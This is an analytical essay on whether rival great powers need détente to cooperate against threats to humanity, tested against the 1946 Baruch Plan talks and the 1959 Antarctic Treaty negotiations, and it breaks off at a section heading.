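# Whether cooperation against threats to all humanity requires détente between great powers

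## The claim, its source and how history can test it

Scholars of international relations disagree about when rival great powers will cooperate against a danger to all of humanity. One view is that such cooperation depends on stable relations between the leading states. On this view, governments that fear each other treat a new danger as another area of competition, so an agreement has to wait until the rivalry eases. A government that wants an agreement should therefore try to ease the rivalry first.

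The Cold War, the great-power rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1945 to 1991, offers evidence for and against the claim. Each state treated the other as its main threat, competed with it for power and influence, and built nuclear forces for a war with it. In the same decades, both governments took part in the campaign that eradicated smallpox, agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons. Yet in 1946, a year after fighting World War II as allies, they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

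Some of the agreements came during a period of détente, a sustained and deliberate easing of tension between rivals. When used with a date, the word refers to the US–Soviet easing of about 1969 to 1979. Other agreements came earlier, during or just after years of crisis over Berlin and Cuba, when there had been at most a thaw, a short easing of weeks or months that leaves the rivalry in place.

### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

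The claim about stable relations draws on securitization theory, a theory of how governments come to treat issues as security problems. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar, proposed the theory at the end of the 1980s and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. Their group is known as the Copenhagen School.

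*Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori 2024) describes how a securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, tells an audience that a valued thing, the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, or at least does not resist, the actor gains permission to break the ordinary rules of politics. Wæver took the idea from the philosophy of speech acts, which begins with the fact that some utterances do things. A promise creates an obligation, and a successful declaration of a security threat creates a license to act. The size of a danger does not settle whether this happens, since some modest dangers are successfully declared security threats and some grave ones never are.

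Vuori distinguishes perceiving a threat, securitizing it, and acting against it, any of which can occur without the others. A government may warn of a threat to humanity and then do nothing. It may also sign a treaty that reduces a danger to everyone while thinking mainly about its own budget or allies, so a treaty does not prove that its signatories saw a threat to humanity.

The early theory dealt mostly with states and other groups of similar size. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained that this was because such groups easily cast one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of the whole system. They then introduced macrosecuritization, which is securitization in which what must be protected is larger than a state. Their four proposed instances were the Cold War, the movement against nuclear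 weapons, climate change and the American-led "war on terror" after 2001.

Two of those four are conflicts. Buzan and Wæver included them because each side in the Cold War claimed to defend a way of life that was good for everyone. They distinguished such ideological claims, and claims on behalf of the existing international order, from claims about physical threats to humanity or the planet. From here on, "macrosecuritization" will mean only the securitization of a physical threat to all of humanity.

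The wider concept still helps explain the difficulty. A macrosecuritization can impose a ranking on lesser security concerns, and the Cold War did this to most of the world's security concerns for some forty years. Anyone who argued after 1945 that nuclear weapons threatened the human species had to compete with a claim that already organized both superpowers' security policy. Claims about threats to humanity also lack supporting legal powers. Vuori points out that most states have laws giving officials special powers in a national emergency, whereas an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly records that a danger exists.

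### Sears's theory of success and failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, turned these ideas into an explanation of why governments so often fail to act against dangers to human survival. He set it out in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He died in March 2023, before he could turn it into a book. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly left the term undefined or assumed security was good. They also note how favorably he viewed security. Wæver himself preferred less security and more ordinary politics, since emergency status tends to shut down debate.

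Sears starts from the premise that no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and then act on it. The great powers collectively fill this role, whether they mean to or not. In his theory, the outcome depends on whether they reach a great-power consensus, meaning they agree that a danger threatens humanity and calls for extraordinary action, or remain divided by rivalry. According to Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, he counted as a great power any state able to destroy humanity, an unusual test that he thought only the United States, Russia and China met.

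Two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. In the first, macrosecuritization, the technology or process itself threatens humanity, and the remedy is mutual restraint. In the second, national securitization, the threat is to the nation, usually from a rival state, and the remedy is to get ahead. An atomic bomb fits both accounts equally well. If the national account prevails in the leading powers, each government fears its rival more than the shared danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

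Sears names three variables that decide which account prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is in the international system. The second is domestic politics, meaning the power and interests of the people who make security claims and their influence over the audiences that matter within the state. The third is what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

He examined ten issues. Four count as at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter, which is the prospect that smoke from burning cities would chill the climate and ruin harvests. The six failures are the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. He studied three issues at length: atomic energy from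 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014, the part of his work that writers on AI policy have since taken up.

The list is less solid than a count of four against six suggests. Four of the ten issues concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the ten are not independent. Scholars also disagree about the successes. Belfield, who admired the work, doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention belonged among them, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. He thought Sears had overlooked a better example, the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, and Belfield's own summary of the successes does not mention ozone. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find no successful macrosecuritization of either nuclear weapons or climate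 change. They attribute this to how policymakers in a system of states think about time. These policymakers tend to "eternalize" a global threat, treating it as a permanent condition, whereas successful macrosecuritization would require treating it as an emergency.

Great-power consensus, as Sears uses the term, is also close to the success he wants to explain, so it is nearly circular to say that macrosecuritization succeeds when the leading states agree that a danger threatens humanity and demands action. The theory adds three variables, but its claim about them is looser than the strict claim that stable relations are indispensable. Sears wrote of conditions that favor one account or the other, so he could explain a success under an unstable balance of power by pointing to unusual leaders or weak domestic opponents. Such a case would refute the strict claim, but it would require Sears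 only to give stability less weight in his theory.

### Three meanings of "stable relations"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "stable," which can describe a balance of power, a political relationship, or merely a brief period of calm in which governments can still communicate.

In Sears's theory, a balance of power is stable when the capabilities of the leading states are not shifting quickly, so that neither expects the other to overtake it soon. The reasoning is familiar from realist thought about international politics. A government that expects to be weaker in ten years has reason to distrust any agreement that restricts it now, and a rising one has reason to delay. A balance can be stable even between states that loathe each other. For much of the 1970s and early 1980s, the two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, while their political relations went from summit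 meetings to open hostility. Evidence of hatred, or even of a war scare, therefore does not refute the theory. An agreement to protect humanity would count against it if great powers made that agreement while the distribution of power between them was changing fast.

Most people who say that rivals must mend their relations first mean political détente. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that protecting humanity from nuclear war chiefly requires restoring relations among the great powers and moving toward "common security." An agreement that hostile governments reached without any sustained easing of relations beforehand would refute this version of the claim, regardless of the balance of power. Political détente and the balance of power can diverge widely, as they did at the end of the Cold War. Relations between Washington and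 Moscow improved sharply after 1985 while Soviet power was declining, and arms control advanced faster than ever. Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, attributed that advance less to shifts in the balance of power than to changes inside the Soviet Union. His explanation fits the case for political détente better than it fits Sears's variable.

The most modest meaning of détente is the absence of an acute crisis and the presence of working channels of communication. If détente means only this, the claim could be refuted only by an agreement made during an acute crisis or between governments with no means of talking. Few such agreements exist, since officials facing a possible imminent war have little time to draft treaties. This version of the claim also gives little support to the view that cooperation must wait for better relations, because Moscow and Washington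 were out of acute crisis for most of the Cold War.

Specialists on nuclear weapons use "stability" in yet another way. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, which is a property of the weapons and can exist between bitter enemies. Trachtenberg (2025) raises a political objection to the word in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He contends that what American officials call stability is the preservation of an order that favors the United States, and that China and Russia want to change it. If he is right, Beijing resents a distribution of power that Washington considers stable, and measuring the distribution alone will not show how a government feels about it.

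### Gray's paradox and the case for cooperation between enemies

Strategists were debating the same question in the narrower field of arms control long before anyone wrote of macrosecuritization. Colin Gray gave the best-known pessimistic answer in *House of Cards* (1992), where he described an "arms control paradox" in which states take less interest in limiting their weapons when they have stronger motives to fight one another. Sibylle Bauer, writing on conventional arms control after the Cold War, summarizes the position as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. On this view, states arm because they want things that others refuse to give them, and they will not surrender the means of winning while the political dispute lasts.

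Gray's followers still make this argument. In his foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Keith Payne restates it as a sequence in which hostility blocks agreement, then eases, and arms control can then progress. Dodge covers a century of cases, from the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 to the limits on nuclear testing, and concludes that negotiating could never by itself improve relations between Washington and Moscow. Trachtenberg applies the argument to the present and considers arms control with Russia and China bound to fail as long as they see the United States as the main obstacle to their ambitions.

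Their evidence supports a slightly different conclusion from the one in Trachtenberg's title. Hostile governments signed many agreements, as Dodge knows, but she argues that the agreements were bad bargains because the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads after the 1972 treaties and broke its commitments when they became inconvenient. "Arms control must fail" can therefore mean either that enemies will not reach an agreement or that the agreement will not restrain them. Historians can test both claims, but they need different facts for each. Testing the paradox also requires a measure of hostility that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise any agreement can be taken as proof that relations were already good enough to make it unnecessary.

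The opposing case dates from the tensest years of the Cold War. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue, *Arms Control*, to a field that had only just begun to attract serious public discussion. A year later Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They wrote that the essence of arms control was a common interest and the possibility of cooperation "even between potential enemies." Jervis recalls that this sounded odd, because claiming common interests with Moscow could look like softness on communism, and most people who cared about disarmament believed either that disarmament would improve political relations or that it could only follow such an improvement. Schelling and Halperin relied on neither belief. They argued that the shared interest lay in military policy itself, where everyone supposed the conflict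 was sharpest.

Their main reason was the danger of a war that neither side wants. Suppose a government values continued peace at P, a war it starts at F, and a war its rival starts at S, where P > F > S. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability q, waiting is worth qS + (1 − q)P, so striking first is better once q exceeds (P − F)/(P − S).

Suppose P is 0 and S is −100. If a first strike brings little advantage, so that F is −80, striking makes sense only if the government thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If the rival's missiles are easy to destroy and F is only −30, the threshold drops to 30 percent. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, so both have reason to raise their estimates of q, and each side's fear can increase the other's until one attacks. An agreement that makes both forces harder to destroy raises the threshold again. This works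 even if the governments like and trust each other no more than before, and it helps most when relations are worst, because q is high then.

Jervis accepts much of this but finds it too mechanical. He argues that discussions of crisis stability focus on the gap between F and S and neglect P, the value that a government places on a future without war. A state that expects its position to deteriorate badly will value peace less. If P falls to −20 in the example with vulnerable missiles, the threshold falls from 30 percent to 12.5. With secure missiles it falls only from 80 to 75. So the shifting balance of power that Sears emphasizes can make a first strike more tempting, and in this example it does so mostly when the missiles are vulnerable. Jervis also concedes much to the other camp on the historical record. He thinks that wars come mainly from political conflicts, and that the enormous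 obstacles to arms control under earlier Soviet leaders vanished under Mikhail Gorbachev. He does not say that nothing would have been possible without that change, and he notes some restraint even during the Second World War, when Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other's forces, though miscalculation may have helped.

Gray and Schelling may each be right about different dangers. The rivalry creates the danger of accidental nuclear war, so it also gives both sides a common interest in preventing one. That reasoning does not apply to limits on a weapon that one side expects to win with. Smallpox and the thinning of the ozone layer were unrelated to the rivalry.

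### What would count as a refutation

If stable relations are necessary for cooperation against threats to humanity, then no such cooperation has happened, or could happen, without them. One clear case of such cooperation without stable relations would refute the claim.

The most informative cases are successes during tense periods, because they count against the claim that détente is required. A failure during a tense period fits the claim, but it also fits many rival explanations, such as a badly designed proposal or a burden that neither side would have accepted even when relations were good. A success during détente also fits the claim, but it does not show that détente was needed. A failure during détente shows only that good relations do not guarantee agreement, which nobody disputes. Successes during tense periods cannot test the weaker claim that stable relations make cooperation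 more likely. That requires comparing rates of cooperation across many cases, as statistical studies of arms control attempt to do.

The evidence comes from seven Cold War episodes: the failed plan for atomic energy of 1945–1946, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the eradication of smallpox between 1958 and 1980, the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the responses to nuclear winter and ozone loss between 1983 and 1987. Antarctica, smallpox and the test ban were not on Sears's list, so they are a fairer test of his ideas than the cases he used to build them.

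Whether any of these is a "clear" case depends on five questions. The first is how tense relations were when the governments made their decision. The date of the decision matters more than the date of the signing, because negotiations can run for years and a treaty that leaders sign when relations have improved may rest on concessions from when they were much worse. The second is whether both governments saw a threat to humanity. Private records of why leaders acted are better evidence of this than public speeches because, as Vuori remarks, talk of global security tends to obscure who is speaking and can lend moral weight to quite parochial interests.

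How much did each state gain or lose from the agreement compared with its rival (its relative gains)? Two enemies may easily renounce something that neither wants. Such a deal would still refute the strict claim if both saw a danger to humanity, but it would be little evidence of whether they could give up something valuable. Which came first, the cooperation or the easing of tension? Payne's sequence puts the easing first, while many advocates of disarmament in the 1950s expected the reverse. A single event, such as a frightening crisis, could also have produced both.

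The last question is whether the agreement held when tension rose again. An agreement that lasts only while relations are good would partly support the pessimists, even if enemies had signed it. Whether an agreement lasts depends a lot on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping it, and on whether either side had a reason to cheat.

### Cold War tension, 1945 to 1991

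Political relations and the balance of power moved on separate schedules, so the outline below keeps them apart.

| Years | Political relations | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1947 | The wartime alliance breaks down. In March 1947 President Truman promises support to states resisting communist pressure. | The United States alone has the atomic bomb. |
| 1948–1953 | Open confrontation: the Soviet blockade of West Berlin (1948–1949) and the Korean War (1950–1953). | Rapid change. The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb in August 1949, and both states test thermonuclear devices by August 1953. |
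| 1953–1957 | A partial thaw after Stalin's death in March 1953, with a summit in Geneva in July 1955. Soviet troops crush the Hungarian uprising in November 1956. | A large American lead in nuclear forces. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, in October 1957, creates fear that the lead is ending. |
| 1958–1962 | Repeated crises: a Soviet ultimatum over Berlin (November 1958), the downing of an American U-2 spy plane (May 1960), the Berlin Wall (August 1961) and the Cuban missile crisis (October 1962). A short thaw surrounds Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. | The United States remains well ahead in numbers, though many Americans believe until 1961 in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor. |
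| 1963–1968 | A thaw after Cuba, with a direct communications link agreed in June 1963. The American war in Vietnam escalates from 1965, and Soviet-led forces invade Czechoslovakia in August 1968. | A Soviet missile buildup narrows the gap. China tests its first atomic bomb in October 1964. |
| 1969–1979 | Détente: talks on strategic arms from November 1969, the Moscow summit of May 1972 and the Helsinki accords of August 1975. Relations fray in the later 1970s and break down when Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December 1979. | Rough nuclear parity. |
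| 1980–1984 | Renewed confrontation. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, and in November Soviet negotiators walk out of talks on intermediate-range missiles. | Parity continues while both states modernize their forces. |
| 1985–1991 | Gorbachev takes office in March 1985. Relations improve from the Geneva summit of that November, and a treaty of December 1987 eliminates intermediate-range missiles. | Soviet power declines, and the Soviet Union dissolves in December 1991. |

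## The failed plan to control atomic energy, 1945–1946

Of the seven episodes, the attempt to put atomic energy under international control best supports the claim that rivals must mend their relations before they can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both said publicly that they wanted to keep atomic energy out of war. They negotiated for six months in 1946 while their relations worsened. The talks ended without an agreement, and each country had a bomb program.

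Relations were poor at the start but not yet hopeless. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and called for international control. In December the Soviet, British and American foreign ministers met in Moscow and proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created on January 24, 1946.

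Much of the damage occurred over the next two months. News broke of a Soviet spy ring, the American diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation with Moscow, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Winston Churchill spoke at Fulton, Missouri, of an "iron curtain" across Europe. According to *The evolution of Stalin's postwar perception of external threat*, the Fulton speech deepened Stalin's suspicion of his former allies, and he told *Pravda* that it was an appeal for war. But in April he met the new American ambassador, who assured him that Truman understood the Soviet wish for security and objected only to how the Soviets pursued it.

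### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The American proposal began as a technical study. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that asked a board of five consultants to find a workable system of control. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In under eight weeks, the board produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

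The consultants first considered a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to enforce it, and unanimously rejected the idea. Making fuel for a power station and making it for a bomb are much the same process until the late stages, so an inspector who found a uranium plant would have learned little about its owner's intentions. One plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and few good scientists would want such a job. Worst of all, each government would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret program.

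They proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made fissionable material, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Governments and companies could still do safe work, such as research with small reactors, under license. This would make inspection much simpler, because any such plant not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with it. The scheme was feasible because every known route to atomic energy began with uranium, which limited what the authority would have to watch.

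The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would give the others a clear warning, and they would have plants of their own to respond with. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, later estimated that warning at about twelve months, or less if the government had prepared in secret.

The consultants' hope of "denaturing" reactor fuel was a weak part of the design. They wanted to mix in another isotope so that the fuel would still produce power but would not readily explode. They admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

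### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present an American plan to the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The plan he presented on June 14 kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

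Baruch's main addition was a demand for swift and certain penalties for violations, which no state could use its veto to escape. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the consultants had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto, which the UN Charter gives to each of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, the only real sanction was the threat of war, and no veto could stop other states from going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto over penalties was essential, which left him little room to give up the demand.

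Baruch also gets the blame for an order of steps that favored the United States, though much of it was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium resources in an early survey, while the United States would give up little and could still walk away. In the report, Barnard and colleagues had made control of raw materials the authority's first job, and they assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed midway. They left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch settled this in his country's favor by proposing that production end only once a full system of control was working.

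Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's taking effect. A committee under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would monitor compliance, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had weapons to destroy. *The Beginnings of the Cold War* notes that it carried out its first postwar nuclear test on July 1, seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

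The Soviet position moved a little, according to cables that David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification. On November 7 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would still have worked within the Security Council system, and the proposal did not change the order in which disarmament and control would happen.

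On December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, a dispatch collected in *1946*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the plan had no chance of adoption by early 1947, though delegates debated it into 1948.

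### Who disarms first

The American and Soviet governments each offered to give up their advantage only after the other had done so. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the Soviet position to a card game. Moscow held two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Washington held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world, and it was asking to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

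Suppose a government values a completed agreement at V, no agreement at 0, and being left exposed partway through at −L. If it expects the other side to carry out its part with probability p, going first is worth pV − (1 − p)L. That is better than no agreement only if p is greater than L/(V + L). When V is 20 and L is 80, the government must be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will carry out its part. If the negotiators can cut L to 20, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

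Negotiators usually limit each side's risk by dividing an agreement into stages. This works badly when the two sides face their main risks at different stages. Much of the Soviet risk came early, when inspectors arrived, because a map of Soviet uranium deposits and atomic plants would have been of lasting use to an enemy. Most of the American risk came late, with the surrender of bombs and factories. Baruch's plan put inspection first, so it exposed the Soviet Union long before the United States. Gromyko's plan would have taken away the American bombs within months, before anyone knew whether the inspectors could do their work, although American engineers would still have known how to build more.

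Both fears had some basis. Inspectors who located Soviet plants would also have located targets for an attack, and while only the United States had the bomb, several prominent generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting it. The United States was demobilizing its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and officials in Washington believed the bomb held those troops back. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both sides. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival. The same conflict arose in later talks on nuclear testing.

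A better sequence of steps might have helped a little. For example, the United States could have frozen bomb production when the uranium survey began, which would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint that the plan let American factories keep making bombs through most of the transition. The freeze would have been a real concession because the American arsenal was tiny. In January 1946, American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, but the true number was about seven. Few officials knew this, and Truman was shocked when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

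### Rivalry or disbelief

Sears classed atomic energy as a failure, a case in which the national account of the danger prevailed over the human one. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, gave a purely national account in January 1946, when he told Congress that without an enforceable ban on atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most."

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but puts more weight on what people believed. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity's future and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians thought it did both. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

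The article connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its dangers are least certain. In 1946 the threat to humanity was still mostly a forecast. By the time governments widely recognized the danger of nuclear weapons, they had built alliances, military services and strategies around them, and giving them up had become difficult. The two superpowers' combined stockpile passed 10,000 warheads by 1959. Deudney observes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that calls for a new world order dominated public debate from about 1945 to 1960, and that they flourished before anyone had built large arsenals or understood what a nuclear war would do to the planet's ecology.

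The lock-in argument has a second part. Many people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were 1 percent a year, the risk would be about 8 percent over a leader's eight years in office and about 63 percent over a century. Each generation can therefore find the gamble tolerable and leave most of the danger to later ones. This explains why the weapons still exist better than it explains why the talks failed in 1946, when only one country had any bombs, and it had only a handful. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who use the same talks as one of their cases, see this tolerance as the habit of "eternalizing" a global threat.

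Rivalry and disbelief affect different terms in the calculation above. Rivalry lowers p, because a government doubts that its enemy will follow through, and it raises L. Disbelief lowers V, because a leader who does not fear an arms race gains little from preventing one. If V falls from 20 to 5 while L stays at 20, the threshold rises from 50 percent to 80 percent. If a leader wants the bomb for its own sake, V can be negative, and then no amount of trust will produce an agreement. Détente can raise p and lower L, but it does much less to raise V.

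To tell whether the plan failed because of rivalry or because leaders didn't believe the bomb endangered everyone, a historian would look first at timing. If rivalry was the cause, support for control should have fallen as relations soured, whereas disbelief should have kept it weak from the beginning. Private papers would show whether leaders talked about a danger to everyone when they had no audience. A historian could also compare officials who faced the same Soviet Union but differed in how much they feared the bomb.

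The timing points to rivalry with Moscow as the reason American support for international control fell. Support dropped after the spy scandal of February 1946, and Truman lost interest by the middle of the year, after deciding that concessions were the wrong response to Soviet policy. Individual cases show the influence of both rivalry and fear of the bomb. In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted Moscow to liberalize its government before any atomic cooperation. By September he had dropped the condition, partly because he had come to fear the bomb more, though he was also about to retire and had little to lose. Oppenheimer had no doubts about the danger, so disbelief cannot explain why by mid-1947 he too thought agreement with Moscow impossible and asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

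Many influential Americans had never been strongly committed to international control. Historians doubt that Baruch was, although he told the commission it had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He and his advisers preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years, and the Soviet test of August 1949 showed that their estimate was close. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to make concessions for an agreement in 1946, whatever they thought of Stalin.

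The evidence about Stalin points more strongly to disbelief. He ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, months before the quarrels over Iran and Fulton, and he does not seem to have feared either the weapon or an arms race. The cables complicate the claim that he never considered control, since he approved wording on inspection, but Holloway cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either, so even this testimony leaves some room for rivalry. Settling the matter would require a Soviet record from late 1945 showing what Stalin would have done had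 he expected the Americans to disarm.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined," meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They think international control might have been saved if the United States and the Soviet Union had been in less conflict in Europe and Asia, if their military power had been equal, if leaders had been far more worried about an arms race, or if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept junior status. The imbalance of power may have mattered as much as the hostility. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, an objection that a friendlier Soviet government might also have raised.

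The case is therefore consistent with the claim but is only weak evidence for it. An easing of tension in 1946 might have sustained American support for longer, but nothing in the cables Holloway describes suggests that it would have led Stalin to stop a program he had begun while the two countries were still allies.

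## The Antarctic Treaty of 1959

On December 1, 1959, thirteen years after the atomic energy talks failed, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other governments signed the Antarctic Treaty. They agreed to keep weapons off the continent and to let each other's inspectors go anywhere on it. Khrushchev had issued his ultimatum over Berlin a year earlier, but he had also visited the United States about two months before the signing. The treaty could therefore be a product of the thaw around his visit or a sign that rivals can cooperate without a thaw.

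### Seven claims that neither superpower recognized

By the 1940s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The worst quarrel was over the Antarctic Peninsula, which points toward South America. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, notes that Britain's claim included all of Argentina's and all but the westernmost ten degrees of Chile's.

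Britain sent two warships to the area in 1948. *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963) reports that in 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party and forced it back onto its ship. A few months later the British tore down huts that Argentina and Chile had put up on Deception Island. All three countries were friends of the United States, which spent years looking for a compromise. In 1948 the United States proposed governing the continent jointly with the claimants, but few claimants liked the idea. Chile suggested setting the question aside for five to ten years. American officials redrafted the Chilean proposal many times before it lapsed, but the treaty later used its main idea.

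Neither superpower recognized any of the claims. Since 1924 the United States had held that discovering land gives no title to it unless settlement follows. It claimed nothing itself but reserved the right to make a claim. The Soviet Union took much the same position in 1950, citing the voyage of a Russian naval officer, Fabian von Bellingshausen, around the continent in 1819–1821. It also demanded a part in any agreement on Antarctica.

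Some people also feared that the other side would build bases in Antarctica. In June 1959 an American missile magazine published "Red threat from Antarctica," and in October *The New York Times* warned that the Soviets could use launching pads there to blackmail the whole Southern Hemisphere. The historian Peter Beck, in *Fifty years on*, thinks people who gave such warnings ignored the short range of the period's missiles and the difficulty of operating on the ice. He argues that governments had little wish to put weapons in Antarctica and mostly wanted to deny the continent to their rivals.

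### The Geophysical Year and the American invitation

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from about 67 countries made coordinated observations of the earth, the atmosphere and the sun. Twelve of those countries built more than 60 stations on Antarctica and the islands around it, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. They worked under what Hayton calls a gentleman's agreement that nobody would gain politically from the work.

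The program also brought a large Soviet presence to the continent. In July 1955 Moscow announced plans for one or possibly two stations. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* describes a network growing to eight or nine. All the Soviet stations built by early 1958 were on land that Australia claimed.

A 1957 U.S. policy paper, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, assumed that the United States would eventually claim territory in Antarctica. It recommended waiting until the Geophysical Year ended, because a sudden claim might wreck cooperation among the scientists, including those from the Soviet Union. After December 31, 1958, the gentleman's agreement would lapse and work in Antarctica would again count toward claims, so all twelve governments faced a possible scramble for territory from that date.

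John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, gave the problem to the diplomat Paul Daniels, who came to favor a treaty that included the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the Soviets out and claim as much land as possible. In January 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, objected that the Soviets did not live up to their agreements. Daniels answered that the United States would have a better chance of observing the Soviets under an international arrangement than without one. Mansfield Sprague, a Defense Department official, said the basic issue was which arrangement would leave the United States best placed against the Soviet Union, an unusually plain statement of concern for relative gains. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records the exchange.

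President Eisenhower heard both sides at a National Security Council meeting on March 6, 1958. Dulles admitted that he had at first agreed with the chiefs, but he had changed his mind because only force could remove the Soviets from Antarctica and other countries would not support excluding them. He saw no likelihood of military use in the near future, but he worried about the next twenty years or more, recalling that nobody had thought much of Alaska when the United States bought it. Burke doubted that bases in Antarctica were feasible. Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, doubted that Moscow would accept the American terms. Eisenhower expected a "tough inspection problem" but approved the policy.

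The United States sent the invitation to eleven governments on May 2, 1958. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (1958), which announced it, proposed continuing the cooperation of the Geophysical Year after the program ended. Diplomats from the twelve countries then held about sixty secret meetings in Washington, according to Berkman's *Common interests in the international space of Antarctica*. The formal conference opened there on October 15, 1959, and lasted less than seven weeks.

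### What the treaty required

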